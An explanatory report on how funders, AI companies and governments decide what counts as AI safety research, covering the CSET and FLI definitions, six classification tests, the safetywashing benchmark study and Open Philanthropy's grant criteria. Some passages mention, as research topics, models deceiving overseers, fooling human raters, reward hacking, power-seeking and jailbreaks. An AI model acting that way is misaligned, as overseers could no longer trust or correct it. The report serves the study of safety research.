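# How funders, AI companies and governments decide what counts as safety research

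## What the safety label is used for

AI safety research is, roughly, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Grantmakers, AI companies and governments all have to decide which projects count, and they do not share a definition. Their decisions affect the figures people quote for the field's papers, workforce, funding and computing power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic part of the field. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a philanthropic funder's draft research agenda, includes a note that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term. In this report, a *safety label* is the decision to count a project as safety research, whoever makes it and for whatever purpose.

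In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a method that used people's judgements of a model's answers to make it follow instructions better. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, lists training of this kind among the representative contributions to AI safety because it gives people more control over what a model does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count it as "capabilities" work, a category that includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, because a chatbot that follows instructions better can do more. The classifications differ because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to map the research that deals with risks from AI, while Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish how they spend their computing power, so that outsiders have a number they could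 use to check whether a company has slowed down.

OpenAI's method is a form of *preference learning*, which means training a model on people's or other models' judgements of which outputs are better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers the second model scores highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that part of the appeal is that people find it easier to judge an answer to a complex language task than to write one. The same procedure can teach a chatbot both to refuse a request for help with a weapon and to write better code.

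*Capabilities research* is work whose main result is that AI systems can do more, or do it better or more cheaply. One example is a new way of training models on less data. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes it from alignment research, which is about getting AI to act as people intend, by what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI papers show what a system can do, whereas alignment papers have to show what nobody can make it do. A score of 99.9 percent on a test is an excellent result for a mainstream paper, but for a safety claim the 0.1 percent of failures matters more.

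Many projects make AI systems both safer and more capable. Such research is called *dual-benefit work*. Preference learning is often dual-benefit, and so is some *interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. A researcher who can follow a model's intermediate computations may catch deception that isn't apparent from its answers, and may also learn how to build a better model.

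### Four users of the label

Grantmakers use the label to help decide who gets money. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with typical grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder was concerned about particular dangers, chiefly AI systems that come to pursue goals nobody gave them, and told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to those dangers. A *threat model* is a stated path by which an AI system could cause a given harm. Work that fit the label was not guaranteed funding, and Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar for some of the 21 areas, such as designing more transparent kinds of model.

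AI companies use the label when they divide staff and computing power between teams, and when they describe that division to outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish three things, including how they allocate their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it spent on AI research and development between July 13 and 20, a figure that depends in large part on which jobs were counted as safety.

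Governments also fund safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* invites researchers to work on "systemic" safety, a category that draws on both studies of AI's effects on people and society and the engineering of safer infrastructure. Governments could also use the safety label when restricting what companies do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that once automated AI research passes a set threshold of risk, policy should reward companies for moving resources out of the risky activities. Companies could put those resources into spreading existing AI more widely or into research that makes automated AI research safer. Officials would then have to decide which projects qualified, and their decisions would affect how much money companies received.

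The fourth group measures the field. Its members don't fund or direct research, but other people use their totals to argue about neglect or progress. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and tracks what share of them focus on safety, on ethics and on race. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also separates safety from ethics, and traces the safety side back to philosophers worried about human extinction. Under such a split, a paper on biased hiring software would most naturally count as ethics. Other counts include bias in safety, so safety's share of papers can change with the definition alone.

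Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field also affect who counts as an expert and who is heard when politicians discuss the subject. A researcher on algorithmic bias may be left out of those discussions if her work isn't classed as "AI safety".

### Two written definitions

Most users of the label never write down a full definition. Two organisations that did are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research on large-scale risks.

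CSET publishes its definition through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which needed one to count papers and trained a classifier to apply it. Research qualifies if its main subject is how to make AI systems do what their makers intended, with "minimal adverse side effects", in real-world use. The rationale is that a system may work well in the laboratory but badly outside it, where the data differ from its training data or someone feeds it malicious inputs.

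The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, which also serves as a funding rule, is based on a much larger harm, an existential catastrophe, which would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, for example through extinction. Research qualifies if it analyses the most likely ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and the kinds of research that could lower the risk. Technical work also qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

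CSET counts work as safety research if it helps AI systems do their intended jobs without harmful side effects in real use, while FLI counts work that bears on whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Each definition can include work that the other excludes, so the second is not just a narrower version of the first. ETO ordinarily counts work on unwanted bias, which would include a project to prevent racial discrimination by software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The Future of Life Institute gives this project as an example of work that does not automatically count. To qualify, the researchers would need a coherent plan for extending it to existential risk. The institute does want papers that list unsolved technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk of extinction, but ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas of this kind.

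The definitions also disagree, though less clearly, about the instruction-following chatbot. ETO includes work on aligning AI with human intentions, and getting a chatbot to do what its user meant reasonably fits that description. The Future of Life Institute requires the same kind of plan for work that raises the general competence of AI systems. Reviewers applying that rule could reasonably disagree about a paper, because the decision depends on what its authors intend to do next.

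### Papers, people, money or compute

People who agree on which work to label as safety research can still publish different totals, because they may be adding up different things. The *unit of account* is whatever they add up: papers, projects, people, money or compute (the computing power used to train and run models). Three theorists might write five safety papers in a year and use almost no compute, so their work would show up in a count of papers but not in a total for compute.

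Anthropic attached a warning of this kind to its own figure. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company said that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share cannot be used to measure the overall effort. The caution is reasonable, but it also benefits a company with a small share.

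The total that safety is measured against matters as much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical model of how a company might split its chips, starts from a reference case with 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety's 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent of research compute (5 parts in 55). Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of the research total, so it isn't directly comparable to a 5 percent share of all compute.

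A project can count toward one total of safety research but not another when the totals use different definitions and units. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them is a California Institute of Technology project to detect biological threats with AI. Its grant belongs in any total of what safety funds paid out, but any papers it produces might well not appear in ETO's count, which ordinarily excludes the use of AI on safety problems that exist independently in other fields.

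### False positives and false negatives

A safety label can be wrong only relative to a definition of safety research. A *false positive* is a project that has the label but does not meet the definition, and a *false negative* is one that meets the definition but does not have the label.

The ten projects below and their labels are invented. In this example, a clerk skimmed the titles and labelled five of them as safety research. The last two columns compare the clerk's decisions with the CSET and FLI definitions, assuming no project comes with the special plan that FLI would accept for borderline work.

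| Project | Clerk's safety label | Against ETO's definition | Against FLI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model not to deceive its overseers | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Stopping AI agents from amassing resources | No | False negative | False negative |
| Making an image classifier resist malicious inputs | Yes | Correct | False positive |
| Helping self-driving cars avoid collisions in snow | Yes | Correct | False positive |
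| Removing racial bias from a reoffending predictor | No | False negative | Correct |
| Listing open problems whose solution would cut extinction risk | Yes | False positive | Correct |
| Predicting burglaries to improve public safety | Yes | False positive | False positive |
| Halving the cost of training a language model | No | Correct | Correct |
| Generating sharper images | No | Correct | Correct |
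| Raising a model's score on a mathematics test | No | Correct | Correct |

The clerk gave five of the ten projects the safety label. By CSET's definition, five is the correct total, but four of the decisions are wrong, with two false positives and two false negatives. By FLI's definition, the same ten decisions include three false positives and one false negative, and the correct total is three.

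The two errors also have different consequences. A false positive leads a grantmaker to fund the wrong project, while a false negative leads it to turn away a project it wanted and may never hear of again. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that regulators or companies could use to limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable. They expect companies to redescribe their work to escape the limit, so they say they would rather class harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. For the safety label, this means accepting false negatives to avoid false positives.

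Westover and Sheffield also note that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities, would meet all their requirements. Limiting capabilities work under this definition would slow AI progress, no company could argue that its work was exempt, and experts would have no reason to disagree about what counts. They don't adopt it, partly because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety. The same definition would make no sense for a grantmaker, because it would leave no work at an AI company to fund.

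ETO, by contrast, made its definition broad on purpose, to include many plausible ideas of what safety means, and it warns readers with a narrower concern that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind. CSET's own publications have used different definitions. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) defined the field by its concern with unintended behaviour and looked at robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn the goals people actually have). That choice suited a short study of how three lines of research had developed, but a measure of the whole field based on it would miss most work on bias, which ETO's later definition includes.

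A definition can therefore serve one purpose well and fail at another, so the first step in any classification is to write down what the count is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do this before defending their own definition. They want a concept that explains what unifies the field and helps to reduce harm from AI, and they judge the candidates on those two points. Narrower purposes are also good reasons to count, but they should be stated just as plainly because they require different data. Seeing whether research on extinction risk is growing requires a list of papers on that risk, while checking whether a company has kept its promise to slow down requires a record of how it used its chips.

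## Six tests for deciding whether a project is safety research

Someone who has written down what a count is for still needs a rule for sorting individual projects. Most of the rules that people use come down to six tests, and a project counts as safety research if:

1. *Stated purpose*: the researchers say the work is meant to make AI safer.
2. *Subject matter*: the topic appears on a list of safety topics.
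3. *Threat model*: the researchers name a harm and explain how the work makes it less likely or less severe.
4. *Net effect*: the work advances safety more than it advances capability.
5. *Additionality*: nobody would have done the work anyway for commercial reasons.
6. *Organisational home*: a safety team did the work or a safety funder paid for it.

### Stated purpose and subject matter

A reviewer can apply the stated-purpose test by reading only the introduction of a paper or the summary of a grant proposal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it as one of three screens in their review. They started with 2,783 papers, most of which came from a database search for AI terms alongside words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 after removing papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, papers that were not mainly about AI, and papers that applied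 only to one narrow field.

This test is unreliable because researchers choose how to describe their own motives. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that when a grantmaker is funding safety, applicants have a reason to describe their work as safety research even if it mostly advances capabilities. The test also misses work by people who have no reason to mention safety. An engineer might improve anomaly detection (spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before) just to keep a factory running, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use anomaly detection as their main example of safety research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

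With a list of topics, researchers don't decide whether their own work counts as safety research. ETO's list includes robustness (coping with unusual or malicious inputs), explainability, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It usually leaves out surveys of AI researchers and most work on privacy. ETO also excludes papers whose relevance is unclear and unrelated papers that only add a short impact assessment at the end. Reviewers can usually decide from the title and abstract, so this test is practical for counting thousands of papers.

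But a single topic can cover very different work. ImageNet-A is a robustness benchmark that tests models on photographs that image-recognition models tend to get wrong. Ren and colleagues found that it ranked models almost exactly as ordinary accuracy did. A robustness test that uses tiny deliberate changes to images did not. A reviewer whose list of safety topics includes "robustness" would count work on both. ETO partly guards against this by excluding general improvements in accuracy and treating papers that rely on benchmark gains to make their case as less likely to qualify. Lists also go out of date because they can't include dangers nobody has thought of yet.

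### Threat model

The threat-model test requires a written argument, which a reviewer can check for gaps. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire that could serve as a template. Researchers use it to state which hazards their work affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also have to describe one way their work could bring dangerous AI closer.

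The harm does not have to be human extinction, although some funders require that. A threat model about hospital software that misreads scans would pass the general test. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue against requiring extinction risk across the whole field. They think the requirement shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures.

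This test wrongly admits projects supported by little more than a plausible argument. Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments on both sides for several research areas. One argument is that work on malicious inputs is unnecessary because a superintelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. Another is that the problem will never go away because attackers improve along with defenders. A reviewer cannot easily choose between them without data.

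This test also misses useful work whose effects are indirect. Accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that requiring a direct link between a project and a particular failure would exclude work on several of them, such as a company's safety culture or the cost of adding safety features. They would instead let researchers explain how their work affects a contributing factor. That is fairer to indirect work, but it makes the test easier to pass because almost any project affects some contributing factor.

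### Net effect

The net-effect test is based on the idea of *differential progress*, which means advancing safety faster than capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 2002 paper on human extinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this idea, as do Ren and colleagues. On this view, a project can improve safety in one respect and still leave the world no safer if it also speeds up the arrival of more dangerous systems.

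Hendrycks and Mazeika begin by arguing that a more intelligent system may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but can also do more damage if it acts destructively or someone misuses it. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted does not make an agent honest or kind. So a researcher who raises a safety score by making the whole model more capable has not shown that overall risk went down. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality".

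They advise researchers to at least improve the balance between safety and capability, and more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capabilities at all. The advice for both is to measure the safety property they care about and some indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. In anomaly detection, for example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at spotting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without adding much accuracy. This is advice about what to work on, whereas Dean and Larsen's rule is a way to classify work, and it counts anything with a capability benefit as capabilities research.

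One reply is that some safety work needs capable systems. Researchers cannot study how a model hides its intentions from its overseers until a model can do so. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are plenty of important and neglected problems to work on in the meantime, and that safety researchers can let everyone else advance capabilities and then use the results. This is a good argument against a safety team building a more powerful model for research, but a weaker one against dual-benefit research, because if everyone else will advance capabilities anyway, a safety project that adds slightly to their progress does little extra harm.

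Another reply is that companies readily adopt methods that improve their products, so a technique with some capability benefit may protect more people than a purer safety technique that nobody uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept part of this argument. They want researchers to reduce the losses in capability and profit from safety features so that developers will include them, and they warn that a method that causes large losses may not be viable without firm regulation. A method can keep these losses small without making a model more capable, so the adoption argument does not defeat their advice. But a project's net effect does depend on how many systems use the method, which no laboratory test can measure.

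The words "more than" are also hard to apply in practice. If a method adds five points on a test of honesty and two on a mathematics exam, the two gains have no common scale.

### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tried to get around this difficulty by using statistics to check whether models scored better on each safety benchmark simply because they were more capable. They call presenting capabilities progress as safety progress *safetywashing*.

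They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with a wide range of scores would not dominate.

Next they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight that the method gives to that benchmark, then

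capabilities score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

This number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, the score had a rank correlation of about 96 percent with the computation used in training.

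Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent.

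Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, and their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities score |
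|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests that carry computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
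| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind did something like this with BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. The other half contain the answer, and the benchmark's creators included them as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported scores on the questions that contain the answer as a safety result, although those scores had a correlation of 76.8 percent with capability, compared with −37.3 percent for the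 ambiguous questions.

With a negative correlation, more capable models did worse, so nobody could pass off a capability gain as progress on that benchmark.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways and compared each with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it has an extra term, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and says it is 60 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95 percent of the time and says it is 95 percent sure. But the Brier score gives the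 first a penalty of 0.24 and the second about 0.05.

### Why a high correlation does not rule a project out

The net-effect test is meant to classify projects, but the study classifies benchmarks. A correlation across 26 models shows whether more capable models tend to score higher, not what a particular technique does to a particular model. A team could raise one model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to stop repeating misconceptions, without changing its ability at mathematics. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate a safety improvement, but they object that researchers drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in work on image robustness. That is a good reason to ask a team for capability scores before and after applying its method, but a poor reason to reject its work because of the benchmark it used.

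A safety property can also be worth having even if it improves as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should put less effort into problems that larger models will solve on their own. This is advice about priorities, and it relies on the benchmark capturing the safety property. In their online summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, they acknowledge that a benchmark may not do so and that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA, for example, appeared to depend less on scale when models were weaker.

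Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their study left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and anomaly detection.

### Replications and replies

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the study. It reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which are in the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capability than to other tests of the same concept, although the link to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability alone explained neither tendency.

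Desai and colleagues also found that the form of a test affects its results. Benchmarks judged by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same concept did. Many of the capability tests in the safetywashing study were multiple choice, as was the version of TruthfulQA with the 81.2 percent correlation, so the shared format may explain some of that correlation.

Small samples also make these correlations less reliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each record is unsafe. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the share of harmless records it recognised was 0.85 across nine models but 0.16 across 20. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but a program that always answered "unsafe"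 would have beaten five of them on that score. The safetywashing study covered 26 chat models, eight of them from the Qwen family, so its individual percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. It also tested only openly downloadable models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones.

If safety is several different things, there may be no single quantity to weigh against capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. The three explained 77 percent of the variation, while a single safety factor explained 47 percent. The ability measured by TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused requests, so a project could improve one without improving the other.

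*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that capability benchmarks describe how well a model performs, while safety benchmarks involve a judgement about which risks are unacceptable and in what setting. If that is right, statistics can show that two tests rank models similarly, but people still have to decide whether what a test measures matters for safety.

The method has worked better for choosing benchmarks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the 2024 data and code to select nine benchmarks for its experiments. Three of the nine, all tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), gave such similar rankings that the researchers averaged them into one.

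### Additionality and organisational home

Additionality concerns what would have happened without the project. A reviewer needs evidence such as whether customers would pay for the result and how many other groups are already working on it. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, a problem may be neglected if it involves rare disasters or the distant future, if most of the harm falls on outsiders, or if researchers do not consider it respectable. They gave adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand malicious inputs, their highest rating for importance and their lowest for neglectedness.

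A strict additionality test would exclude much important work. Carmakers have strong commercial reasons to stop self-driving cars from hitting people, but the research still prevents deaths. The same work could also stop counting as safety research if customers began to demand something that only safety researchers used to care about. And plenty of unprofitable research has nothing to do with safety, so additionality cannot define safety research on its own. The test is most useful to grantmakers, who want to know what their money will add.

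Organisational home is the easiest test to apply, because it requires only a staff list or a grant record. It makes some sense, since people who work on safety full time may be better at noticing dangers and more likely to follow them up. But Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for the habit of treating research as safety-relevant because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. They say some of this research would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper if it had a different framing and different authors. Their example of a confused area is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully judge. They found that it was popular with safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that two datasets used in its experiments, QuALITY and GPQA, mostly measured capability.

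The test misses safety work done outside safety teams. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that many companies had no safety research team. By this test, those companies did no safety research, even if their engineers spent months making products more reliable.

### One project under all six tests

Suppose a safety team at an AI company trains a chatbot to recheck its factual claims before it answers. The team says it wants chatbots to stop misleading people, and is particularly worried about patients who act on false medical advice. It tests the chatbot on 100 medical questions before and after the training. Before, the chatbot gives 70 correct answers and 20 false ones, and says "I don't know" 10 times. Afterwards, it gives 76 correct answers and 12 false ones, and says "I don't know" 12 times.

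| Test | Safety research? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes | The team says it wants to stop chatbots from misleading people | A paper that talked only about customer satisfaction |
| Subject matter | Probably | False answers are a harmful side effect in real use, but ETO leaves out general gains in accuracy | A method presented as a way to improve accuracy on any task |
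| Threat model | Yes | The team names a harm and shows fewer false answers to medical questions | A funder that accepts only threats to humanity's survival |
| Net effect | Probably not | Correct answers rose by six and admissions of ignorance by only two, so most of the gain is accuracy | A gain that came mainly from admitting ignorance |
| Additionality | No | Customers want accurate chatbots, so the company would probably have done the work anyway | Evidence that the company had refused to fund it as a product improvement |
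| Organisational home | Yes | A safety team did the work | The same work by the company's product team |

The answer under the net-effect test depends on what "reducing false statements" means. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty because greater accuracy is plainly a capability. The answer also depends on how truthfulness is scored. Ren and colleagues tested chat models that wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA. A score that gave credit for any answer that wasn't false, including "I have no comment", had a 32.8 percent correlation with capability. When answers also had to be informative to get credit, the correlation was 72.9 percent.

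The team could change its method so that the chatbot still gives 70 correct answers but gives 12 false ones and says "I don't know" 18 times. This would reduce false statements by the same amount without increasing accuracy, so the project would have a much better case for passing the net-effect test. But the chatbot would also fail to answer eight more questions in every hundred than before the training, and the company might decide not to release it.

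## How grantmakers screen proposals

Grantmakers seldom rely on one test. They announce what they want to fund, reject applications that don't fit, choose among the rest, and then categorize each grant in their records. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, described the early steps in unusual detail when it invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 2025.

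### An application to Open Philanthropy

Suppose a university team wants money to build a lie detector for chatbots. A language model turns a question into an answer through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that learns to recognise patterns in them. The team thinks the activations differ when a chatbot is about to state something false, so a probe could warn the user.

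The team would first look for its subject among the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which sorts them into five groups. Five areas concern attacks on models and defences against them, and five concern sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving human overseers. Seven are about making models more transparent, two are about theoretical grounds for trusting them, and the last two are miscellaneous. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and put a dagger beside the three areas where it would set a high bar. The lie detector fits "activation monitoring", which has neither mark.

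This is a loose subject-matter test. Open Philanthropy said its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and it expected to fund some projects that matched none of the 21 areas. A topic's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean the funder thought it was unrelated to safety.

Next the team would send a 300-word expression of interest and wait about two weeks for a reply. At some point the funder's staff might ask how the project related to its concerns about AI agents with goals of their own, or about safety methods that would stop working on systems far more capable than people. The team could answer that a model with hidden goals would sometimes have to lie about them, and that a probe might detect the lies. That answer would pass a threat-model test, though 300 words leave little room for an argument a reviewer could check.

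If Open Philanthropy's staff were interested, they would ask for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of the organisation. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Open Philanthropy also limited overheads to 10 percent of a project's direct costs. A university that insisted on more might have had to withdraw, even if its project was valuable for safety.

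### Criteria that rule work out

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide, gives specific eligibility criteria for most of the 21 areas. The important criterion for the lie detector is that the team must compare its probe with a strong alternative. If the team had plenty of labelled examples of true and false statements, it would have to fine-tune the chatbot itself to spot falsehoods and see which method did better. If it had few examples, it could prompt a model to spot them instead. A probe that did worse than the alternative could still be useful if combining the two improved results.

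Open Philanthropy had a similar rule for projects that apply interpretability to practical problems. Applicants had to "compare the strongest white- and black-box baselines available", where white-box methods use a model's internals and black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The funder required this because researchers had found few cases in which white-box methods performed better. In one experiment on reducing bias, adjusting a model's internal features worked no better than a good prompt. The rule applies none of the six tests. Although Open Philanthropy listed it under eligibility, it is a standard of quality because it concerns whether an experiment could show that a method is useful.

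Open Philanthropy applied an additionality test to research on training small models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, where people can monitor it. AI companies were already building models that reason at length in text because such models perform well, so Open Philanthropy wanted projects that went "further toward externalized reasoning than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". The test would exclude a project that only reproduced what companies were doing, even if the result was easier to monitor.

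Open Philanthropy's criterion on preference learning is closer to the threat-model test. Open Philanthropy was worried that models would learn to fool the people who rate their answers, so it wanted studies in which human raters made mistakes that a model could exploit. It did not want projects that "merely demonstrate that e.g., a learned reward model is hackable". In RLHF, a reward model is a second model that stands in for the raters. Both kinds of project are about flaws in preference learning, so both would qualify under a list of topics, but only studies with fallible human raters address the harm Open Philanthropy was worried about.

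The most debatable exclusion is in the area on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a goal it shouldn't have, and ruled out cases in which it merely hallucinates or misunderstands. It explained that "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make models more capable. This is another appeal to additionality, similar to Ren and colleagues' advice to leave alone the problems that larger models will solve. But it depends on a forecast, and incompetent failures may harm a hospital that uses a chatbot today as easily as competent ones. Open Philanthropy also did not apply the rule everywhere. In the area on activation monitoring, it was especially interested in probes that track whether statements are true, so a team studying false statements could be eligible in one area and ineligible in another.

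None of the area criteria required applicants to show that their work would not make AI more capable, and some of the suggested projects could well make it more capable. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to use interpretability to draw out a model's full abilities during safety tests, and noted that a strong version of this could also improve models after training. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, it preferred methods that might compete with current ones on efficiency. Its evaluators may have privately weighed the risk of speeding up AI progress, but the written criteria don't give outsiders grounds to assume that these grants passed a net-effect test.

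Some smaller funders do write such a test down. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists the downside risks that its grantmakers try to screen out, including work that might significantly speed up AI progress and work that could make dangerous AI look safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact, excludes projects whose main contribution is a system that performs better at some task, if the safety analysis is secondary or added afterwards. It considers such work "out of scope regardless of framing".

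### Coefficient Giving in 2026

The 2025 call has closed, and Coefficient Giving now warns that some of the guide's content may be out of date. In September 2026 the funder was running a different kind of call, *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the funder explains that it receives no promising applications for most of the activities it thinks would help the world through the arrival of very powerful AI. Its examples of gaps include policy work in neglected countries, better written specifications of how models should behave, and information security for AI development.

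The emphasis on problems that nobody owns makes additionality more prominent than it was in 2025. Several of the examples also would not have fit easily into the 21 technical areas. The mix of Coefficient Giving's safety grants is likely to differ between the two years because the funder asked for different things, even if researchers' interests stayed the same.

### What other funders leave out

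The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a connection to existential catastrophe. Interpretability research counts "to the extent that" it helps people analyse whether a system's future behaviour could cause such a catastrophe, including in situations that may differ from those it has met. The lie detector's eligibility therefore depends on what the team does with it. The team would have a good claim if its probe caught a model concealing its plans from its overseers, but not if it only caught wrong dates in history essays. The Future of Life Institute also counts research on cybersecurity threats to advanced AI, though specialists in that subject may never describe their work as AI safety.

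Schmidt Sciences took nearly the opposite position in its 2024 draft agenda. It said it would not fund research into catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and self-replicating AI. It also listed "Methods for improving AI safety" as out of scope. The programme was meant to build a science of testing, so it would pay for better ways to measure whether a model was safe, but not for new techniques to make one safer.

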